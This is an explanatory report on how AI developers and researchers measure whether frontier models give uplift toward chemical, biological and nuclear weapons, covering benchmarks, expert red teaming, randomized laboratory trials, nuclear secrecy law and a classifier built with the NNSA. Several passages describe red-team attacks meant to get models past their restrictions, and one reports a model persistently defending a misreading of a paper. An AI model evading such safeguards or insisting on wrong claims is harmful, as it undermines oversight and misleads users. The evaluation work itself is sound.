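A model that beats the experts does not prove that a novice could now make a weapon. Some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and a written test can't measure it. Attackers also need equipment and materials. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the obstacle of hands-on skill, since virologists do not rank it far above other skills. But they agree that existing tests barely cover hands-on skill or access to equipment and materials, and they call a high benchmark score "highly ambiguous".

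Developers have responded to this ambiguity in different ways. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. Ho and Berg think this precaution was largely justified, though they do not think the tests gave strong evidence that amateurs could succeed.

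Reflection compared Beam with other open-weight models instead. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models and about twice the expert score. Reflection still rated its biological risk as "Limited", meaning it adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. It also considered other evidence, including a small trial with human participants. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker could download a rival model. But each release becomes part of the standard for the next, so a series of models could improve a great deal without any one appearing to add much risk.

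### What experts find when they question a model themselves

Three specialists at SecureBio, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, tested GPT-5.5 to find out how willing it was to answer high-risk questions and how much it knew.

In one exchange, the model received a research aim and a description of a set of samples, and had to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a study that researchers had carried out but not yet published. It then interpreted two figures from that study correctly, and more completely than GPT-5.4 did. Because the study was unpublished, the model could not have memorised the answer. The exchange covers only one study, but it is stronger evidence of scientific reasoning than a multiple-choice score.

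The specialists also found a fault that a single score would not show. The model misread a published paper, a mistake a novice might never have noticed, and kept defending its reading until the expert pointed out the error.

This kind of work produces a written judgement. SecureBio's experts described the model's knowledge as impressively nuanced. They concluded that its refusals probably limited how much it could help novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. There was no control group. The experts compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, but the models' different safeguards made the comparison difficult. They also did not measure what a person could have achieved with a search engine, an omission that Vaccaro and colleagues criticise.

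Red-team exercises can include control groups. Chan and colleagues cite a RAND exercise in which some red teams planned attacks with a language model and others without one. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. But they tested earlier models, and learning whether the result still holds would require repeating the exercise.

Experts may also disagree. SecureBio published a joint summary without separate ratings, so a reader can't tell how much its three specialists agreed. The 12-point gap between the median scientist and the consensus on ProtocolQA suggests that one expert's opinion is not very reliable. Evaluators could measure the disagreement by having two or more experts grade the same replies separately, but this would at least double the grading time.

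Testers need to know enough to recognise a good answer, and the developer has to trust them with what they find. Ho and Berg note that developers often don't report who did the red teaming and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the developer chose and vetted suitable people. Some secrecy is sensible, but Ho and Berg doubt that the need for secrecy explains everything developers omit.

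### How many hours developers report

SecureBio spent 22 hours red teaming GPT-5.5. Reflection reports 1,500 hours for Beam, 1,000 with Handshake and 500 with Mercor, both outside companies. That is about nine months of full-time work for one person.

The hours covered 13 kinds of harm, including biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm, copyright and privacy. Reflection doesn't say how it divided the hours. An equal split would give about 115 to each kind, or 230 to biological and chemical weapons together.

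Reflection's testing also had a different purpose. Its outside testers worked on versions of the model trained for safety, and the company used the failures they found to train it further. This mainly tests whether the model refuses, whereas SecureBio's experts also wanted to test its knowledge. Reflection's own staff made more than 2,000 attempts to get past the model's restrictions in 96 hours, or about three minutes per attempt if those are person-hours. That may be enough time to see that a model has broken a rule, but not to judge whether its laboratory advice would work.

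### Is the information already public?

Developers sometimes reply that a model gave experts nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. Reflection, for example, concluded that Beam's knowledge of chemistry did not go beyond general, publicly available science. If that is right, the model may add little risk even when its answers look alarming.

The reply is hard to check without a control group, and it doesn't cover everything a model can do. Information can be public but scattered across hundreds of papers, and much of the work is finding it, putting it in order and spotting what is wrong. SecureBio's experts watched GPT-5.5 collect complex but legitimate stem-cell methods from the literature and turn them into clear steps, with advice on likely problems. The model usually refused to write out protocols for riskier work, but it sometimes supplied search terms to find existing ones.

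The VCT also counts against the reply. The virologists averaged 22.1% although they could use the internet, so search was evidently not enough for troubleshooting problems like these, even for people who knew what to look for. But the VCT leaves out openly hazardous material, so it can't show whether the same is true of the most dangerous knowledge.

### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones. Of the three public benchmarks that Ho and Berg found developers using most often, only WMDP covers chemical weapons. Reflection's own assessment of Beam's biological risk used four question sets, two computer-based design tasks, a refusal test and a small trial with human participants. For chemical weapons, Reflection reported one benchmark, the chemistry part of WMDP, and relied on outside companies for the rest.

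That benchmark has 408 multiple-choice questions on subjects including obtaining materials, making and purifying a substance, and using it. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li and colleagues chose questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. They checked their biology questions against a private, more hazardous set, but report no such check for chemistry.

They also describe obstacles that a written test can't reproduce. An attacker would usually have to work outside a regulated laboratory, without the large chemical suppliers and without attracting the authorities' attention. Processes that are routine in a well-equipped laboratory become much harder under those conditions. A model that can answer textbook chemistry questions might still be unable to help someone improvise.

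Scores on the chemistry questions ranged from 58.6% to 78.2% across the models Reflection tested, and Beam scored 62.4%. Reflection compared these results with each other and with the 25% expected from guessing, but not with chemists' scores. The results therefore can't support even the old argument that a model is safe because it knows less than an expert.

The method may also have understated what some of the models could do. Reflection's software recorded which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability. It did not let the models write anything, so those that perform better when they reason at length could not do so. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, by contrast, testers ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, and it scored 73.3% on the chemistry test. The margin of error is about four points, twice that for the biology questions, because the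 chemistry test is much shorter.

Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, to attack Beam with an automated system that tried to obtain operational help with chemical weapons. Software or graders scored each attempt against a rubric worth 18 to 20 points, and an attempt needed 13 or 14 points to count as a success. Few attempts succeeded, and more than half of the scenarios had no successful attempt.

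The rubric measures how much specific detail the model provided, but nobody tested whether the chemistry would work. Reflection reports 50 scenarios, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150: 85 on chemical weapons, 35 on explosives and 30 on illegal drugs. If those proportions hold, more than two-fifths of the "chemical weapons" test concerned explosives or illegal drugs.

Practical tests with harmless chemicals could fill part of the gap. Chan and colleagues describe two research systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, in which GPT-4 used specialist software and automated equipment to plan and carry out chemical reactions. An evaluator could set similar tasks, using safe reactions that demand the same skills as dangerous ones, and check whether the product was correct. This would test more than recall but would require a laboratory, chemists to choose the reactions, and time to run them.

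## What does it take to measure uplift with human participants?

A trial with human participants can show how much a model would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, which written tests can't. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published laboratory trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

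*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating the full comparison instead of using "human uplift study", a name that researchers use for different things. Described this way, the trial estimated the effect of mid-2025 frontier models, compared with internet access alone, on whether people with almost no laboratory experience could complete three tasks.

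### How the trial worked

The trial randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Participants came to a secured laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, but none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

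The tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used low-risk materials and did not together form a usable process. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants attempted three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. In a fifth task, they measured a quantity of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

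Keeping the comparison fair took a lot of work. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool for the internet arm, including the AI summaries in search engines, and blocked email and messaging for everyone. The arms worked in separate rooms. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled the two arms' samples together, so the scientists assessing them didn't know which arm each came from. Active Site also registered the main outcome before the trial started, and its statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used a model. This prevented the team from choosing a measure that suited it after seeing the results.

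An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and safety officers watched the sessions. The team also had to change some of its plans. On the second day, it relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up because so few participants were meeting it. After the last session, but before it learned who was in which arm, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark.

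### What the participants achieved

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four participants who had access to models completed the core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet. The ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

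After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is above 1, even though fewer people finished the sequence with language models than without, because it also draws on the tasks where people with language models did better. Because the team had not planned this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered before the study.

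Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and participants with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment, because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each arm.

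Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Those with access to models also found them less useful in week eight than in week two.

### What the trial could and could not have detected

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the other arm to complete the core sequence. With those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The internet arm succeeded at growing cells about as often as they had expected. But 18% of that arm succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a virus, compared with the 58.5% and 42% they had expected.

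The low success rates left the trial with much less statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. The constant 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

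Suppose models double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The part in square brackets then comes to 1.181, and

n = 1.181² ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320.

For a rise of 15 percentage points, to 21.6%, the calculation is

n = 1.369² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 83.

The table gives the numbers for several effects. The last column is the total number of people multiplied by about $12,400, the trial's cost per participant.

| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | People per arm | Cost of both arms |
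|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the base rate | 9.2% | 1,640 | $41 million |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 320 | $7.9 million |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 102 | $2.5 million |
| 15 points higher | 21.6% | 83 | $2.1 million |
| 5 times | 33% | 35 | $0.9 million |

These costs are rough estimates, because the fixed cost per participant falls as a trial gets larger.

The trial had 76 or 77 people per arm and used a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and needs slightly fewer people. This gave it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point rise in the success rate. Hong and colleagues put its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at only 36%, so it was far too small to do that reliably, and its chance of detecting a tripling at 73%. Because five people in the internet arm succeeded, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically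 significant.

The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that they doubled the share who could. A doubling could matter because, if the number of people attempting an attack stayed the same, twice as many would get through this stage. Larger effects are easier to detect. A trial with 35 people per arm would be enough to find a fivefold uplift, which forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

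Even an easier task can require many participants. More than half of each arm succeeded at growing cells, and the gap between the arms was 13.5 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 200 people per arm, because chance differences between groups are larger when success rates are near 50%. Recording how far each person gets makes better use of the data, since someone who fails at the last step then scores higher than someone who never starts.

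### What the trial cost

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or $80 for each hour of laboratory time offered to them. The trial also took four people's full attention for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants before the eight weeks could begin.

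Righetti argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, especially people good at operations. He points out that benchmarks are expensive too, with an estimated cost of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Each benchmark cost roughly $1,200 per question, about a tenth of the trial's cost per participant.

The comparison is fair only for the first use. A developer can run an existing question set on a new model for a few hundred dollars at most. To repeat the trial, Active Site would have to recruit new people, because the first group are no longer novices. Righetti responds that models outscore the experts on most benchmarks within months. If a $0.4 million test is useful as evidence of safety only until models outscore the experts, its cost per year is close to that of a trial.

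He also notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that giving participants another model is easy once they are in the laboratory. But if everyone in one arm can use several models, the result applies to the whole set. Measuring how much a particular model helps would take a separate arm with its own participants.

His argument about talent is plausible for the largest developers. They can find $1.9 million more easily than they can find four people able to run a biology laboratory, a blinded trial and a monitored computer network at once. The price alone could rule out a trial for a small company, and the $7.9 million needed to detect a doubling is a large sum for most funders.

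Time is harder to find than money. The laboratory work alone took longer than developers usually have before a launch, and four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR's post. Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session, so the treatment changed during the experiment. The paper came out in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session. Righetti and the Frontier Model Forum both favor running large trials periodically, and Righetti would use them to check the quicker tests.

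The Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The trial's registration and analysis code are public, so outsiders can check whether the team kept to its plan.

### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A small pilot is quicker to run but can show very little about the size of an effect. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and those who failed could try again.

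Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, as did one of those without it. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without had completed it. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without.

If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as favourable as the first result, an apparent tripling, about a quarter of the time. With five people in each group, even a one-sided test needs a gap of four successes to reach significance. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate of both groups and made any difference harder to see.

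Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not rely on statistical significance at all, because people and circumstances vary too much. They recommend observing in detail how people use a model and where it fails to help. In an earlier version of their study, a ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A success rate would not have revealed that problem, or that a developer might limit misuse by having a model refuse to give instructions for specific equipment.

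But a developer that has promised to act at a capability threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, which observation alone can't establish. Hong and colleagues registered a main outcome to measure the effect and also recorded every step, search and prompt.

The Los Alamos team also recommends a task so hard that almost nobody in the control group can complete it. This works well if the model has a large effect. A modest trial would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 0% to 20%. But if the rate rose only from 0% to 3%, nearly everyone in both groups would fail and the trial would not detect the difference. Researchers can reduce this risk by dividing the task into parts and letting people attempt each part even if they failed the one before, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest.

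### Novices at a computer

Studies are easier to run without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, worked on coding problems, each with or without models.

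The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% when they had models. The study's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so with the rounded figures the calculation is

(0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.9.

The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, which is still a large effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

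On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which is above the virologists' average. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with help from models scored 25.3%, so many of the novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers.

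The participants could use some of the same models as participants in the laboratory trial, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the age of the models can't explain why only one study found a large effect. The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. A model can largely answer a written question, but it can't handle cells or detect that a sample is contaminated. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed, and regard practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

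The study also had weaknesses that a more expensive design would avoid. Ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, so the habits of one or two could affect the results. The researchers used a fixed rule instead of random assignment to decide when those ten could use language models. The ten also knew the study was about language models, and may have tried harder when they had one. On the longest virology problem, people without models did slightly better, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

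### Attack plans that nobody carries out

In July 2026, Amazon staff and outside specialists published a much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). To test an unreleased frontier model, they asked 527 non-experts to write plans across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The team invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered.

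Each domain had three groups. One planned an attack with a search engine, another planned with the model, and the third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale's range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

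Only the radiological domain met that standard. Amazon then trained the model further, updated its content filter and repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

A developer that relied on expert red teaming alone would have raised the alarm in all four domains. The experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, and every domain crossed the study's threshold for this measure. But the control groups showed that, in three of the domains, good instruction did not lead to plans clearly better than those people could write with a search engine.

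That doesn't prove the model gave no help in those three domains. When researchers test many measures, some will look significant by chance, so the team used a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. With 45 people using the model and 90 without it, a single comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the correction covered 20 comparisons, the difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same power.

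Also, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans could come from having more time. The team guarded against this partly by requiring an improvement in new plans as well.

Most of the specialists' labour went into grading. The groups produced about 700 plans, and four to six experts graded each one, which makes at least 2,800 gradings. Gupta and colleagues say this workload limits how far the method can scale. A more basic limit is that nobody is allowed to carry out the plans, so an expert's estimate that one would succeed remains an opinion. The laboratory trial did measure what people could physically do, but only for a few harmless steps.

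### Better users and newer models

Trials may understate the risk because the participants use the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Some hardly used the models at all. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use them well, and could add software that others have built around them. The computer-based study also suggests that novices use models badly, since the models often scored higher on their own.

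The laboratory results only weakly support this objection. People who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells, but the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Some people may also have used the models more because they were struggling. A future trial could test the objection directly by training one group thoroughly in using models for laboratory work.

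The age of the models is a more serious problem. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently incorrect, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding people back (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. In their main example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method for assembling DNA, and a 2026 model chose the right ones.

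That makes the 2025 result less reassuring about current models. Assembling DNA was part of the core sequence, and it was the only task in which the arm with models had the lower success rate. With better advice, more people might complete it. Only a new trial can show how many, because participants would still have to ask the right question, follow the answer and carry out the remaining tasks.

The low success rates can also make the risk seem lower than it is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, the share of participants who finished a demanding sequence within eight weeks, 6.6%, is a poor guide to how many people could manage something easier. In the internet arm, 55% learned to grow cells without a teacher or a language model.

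### A laboratory with everything in it

The trial may also have made the work look easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, the right materials and a place where participants could fail safely. It divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. It also switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

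These conditions clearly exaggerate how many novices could do the whole job alone. Their effect on uplift is less certain, because both arms had the same laboratory. If models are good at helping people find suppliers and set up equipment, a trial that leaves out those stages will understate uplift. But the trial will overstate uplift if people without a laboratory would fail no matter what advice they got. Gupta and colleagues included acquisition in their attack plans, but could test that stage only on paper.

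Switching off the filters may not have changed much. In the computer-based study, about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### Would it be better to test experts?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study in these trials. Someone with partial training can recognise a bad answer and ask a precise question, and may need help with only one or two steps. Such people would probably benefit from a better model before complete beginners do, so evaluators who wait for novices to succeed could notice the danger late. Two past attacks lend some support to this view. Trained scientists worked on the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

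The case for studying novices is that they vastly outnumber experts. Even a small improvement in novices' chances of success could add more potential attackers than a large improvement among a few thousand experts. The two groups also raise different concerns, since a novice would probably try to follow a known method and an expert might try to develop a new one.

Trials with experts would be harder to run. In his METR post, Righetti notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that the work would need closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do, so two randomly chosen groups could be unequal unless they were large.

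A crossover design would reduce that problem. Each expert would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, with half of them starting with the model, so that each person served as their own comparison. If a person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed, as a share of those needed for a trial with two separate arms, is

(1 − ρ) ÷ 2.

In a crossover trial, each expert does one task with the AI model and another without it. If experts' scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.6, the trial would need 20 experts where an ordinary trial needed 100. But each expert would have to give twice as much time, and what they learned in the first task could help them in the second. The researchers would also need two tasks of equal difficulty, and would have to pilot both on other experts first.

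## Why do nuclear evaluations depend on governments?

AI developers need a government to do at least some of the testing for nuclear weapons capabilities, because US law keeps secret much of the information needed to grade a model's answers. The Virology Capabilities Test could use virologists to help write its questions and answers, but a company can't recruit nuclear weapons experts in the same way. Its staff may be able to tell that a model's answer sounds plausible. However, the people who know whether the design would work mostly hold security clearances, and they aren't allowed to explain it to anyone who doesn't.

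### What US law keeps secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* notes that the category excludes declassified information. A company can therefore still test a model on textbook reactor physics.

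Documents that contain only ordinary national security secrets become public automatically on a set date or after a set event, unless an official exempts them. Restricted Data has no such expiry. Only Department of Energy reviewers can declassify a document that contains it, according to the department's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a guide for officials who handle classified papers.

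Under a doctrine known as "born secret", information about how to design nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen with no access to secret documents. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, applies the doctrine to language models. It describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using public sources. The government then classified his work. Three years later, the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The article's author had used interviews and public information, but the government argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before. The court granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

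Zhang and Henderson think a language model's output could well count as Restricted Data because the model combines scattered public sources. They suggest that an open-weight model's weights might also count if the public could extract the information from them. The developer could not recall those weights after release.

The doctrine may be less automatic than its name suggests. Under *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), in that year's edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, privately generated information became Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decided so in writing. The ruling on the magazine does not bind other courts, and Zhang and Henderson cite no case about a language model. But the penalties are serious enough to make a company cautious. Someone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure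 the United States can face a fine and prison.

### Clearances, computers and reports

Outside the Defense Department, a person needs a "Q" clearance, which involves a full background investigation, to see Restricted Data at the Secret or Top Secret level. An "L" clearance, with lighter checks, is enough only for the Confidential level. Q clearances once took so long that they were impractical for soldiers who changed posts often, and in 1954 Congress created a separate category for information about the military use of nuclear weapons. If a company began hiring graders a few weeks before a launch, it would probably be too late unless the graders already had clearances.

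Private organisations can get permits to see some Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 725.6* excludes Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons from these permits. A permit would therefore not give a tester the answers to the most important questions. Permit holders must also classify and mark any Restricted Data they generate, according to the same code's *Review, classification and marking of classified information*.

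Rules about computers are a further obstacle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security of automatic data processing (ADP) systems*, which applies to nuclear licensees and some others, forbids them to process or produce classified information on a computer system unless the system and its security procedures have been approved. If a language model wrote a correct weapon design during a test on an ordinary server, it would have produced classified information there. Running the model inside a secured government environment avoids the problem, but someone has to install it there first.

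Reporting the results is difficult too. A useful evaluation report gives the question, the model's answer and the reason for the mark, and any of these could be secret. Even the mark alone can reveal information, because a company that submitted ten versions of a design and found out which one the grader accepted would learn more about the design.

Some developers employ people with clearances. When OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US national laboratories, it said that cleared researchers would review how the laboratories used them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Such staff could discuss a classified result with the government but couldn't pass the details to uncleared colleagues who train the model.

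### How the NNSA tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

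Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so at least part of that testing came after the launch. The testing could improve later safeguards, but it could not fully inform the decision to release that model.

The company did not disclose what the NNSA found, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude gave dangerous help. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public account also doesn't give the number of specialists or the hours they spent, both of which SecureBio published for its red teaming of GPT-5.5.

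Each side also had to withhold information from the other, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains.

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Claude's answers in the secured environment, and the classified knowledge needed to judge them | Anthropic's private user data |
| Anthropic | A list of warning signs, example prompts, and feedback on test results | The information that the NNSA had to keep classified |
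| The public | A description of the process and some accuracy figures | The red-team findings |

### From a year of red teaming to an automated filter

After a year of testing, the NNSA used what it learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which help distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.

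Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The company announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), 16 months after the red teaming began. The classifier works in real time, but it took cleared specialists much longer to learn what to look for and put it in a form they could share.

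Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on artificial prompts because the agency couldn't reveal its secrets and the company couldn't hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic expanded the NNSA's examples into more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

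The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly how many prompts of each kind were in the test. If h is the share that were concerning, the only errors were the 5.2% of those prompts that the classifier missed, so

1 − 0.052h = 0.962,

and h is about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 concerning ones and 81 harmless ones.

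Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would have a 44% chance of making no such mistake in the test. Suppose that in ordinary use, 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 20 of them are concerning. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

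The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. While the Middle East was in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier worked well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

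Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets (summarised in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*). The cases of Phillips and *The Progressive* weaken that argument, since in both the government objected to what someone had put together without secret documents. But Khlaaf is right that the accuracy figures measure whether the classifier recognises a type of conversation, not what Claude knows. Finding out whether a new model gives better weapons advice than the last one would still take specialists with security clearance.

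Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Another company might then build its filter in much less time, but it would still need someone to test its own models.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body within NIST, has agreements with more developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute (its name until June 2025), it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The newer agreements support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

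Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none, which helps it avoid the refusals that hampered SecureBio's tests. Specialists from elsewhere in government can join the evaluations, and they regularly send feedback through a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS).

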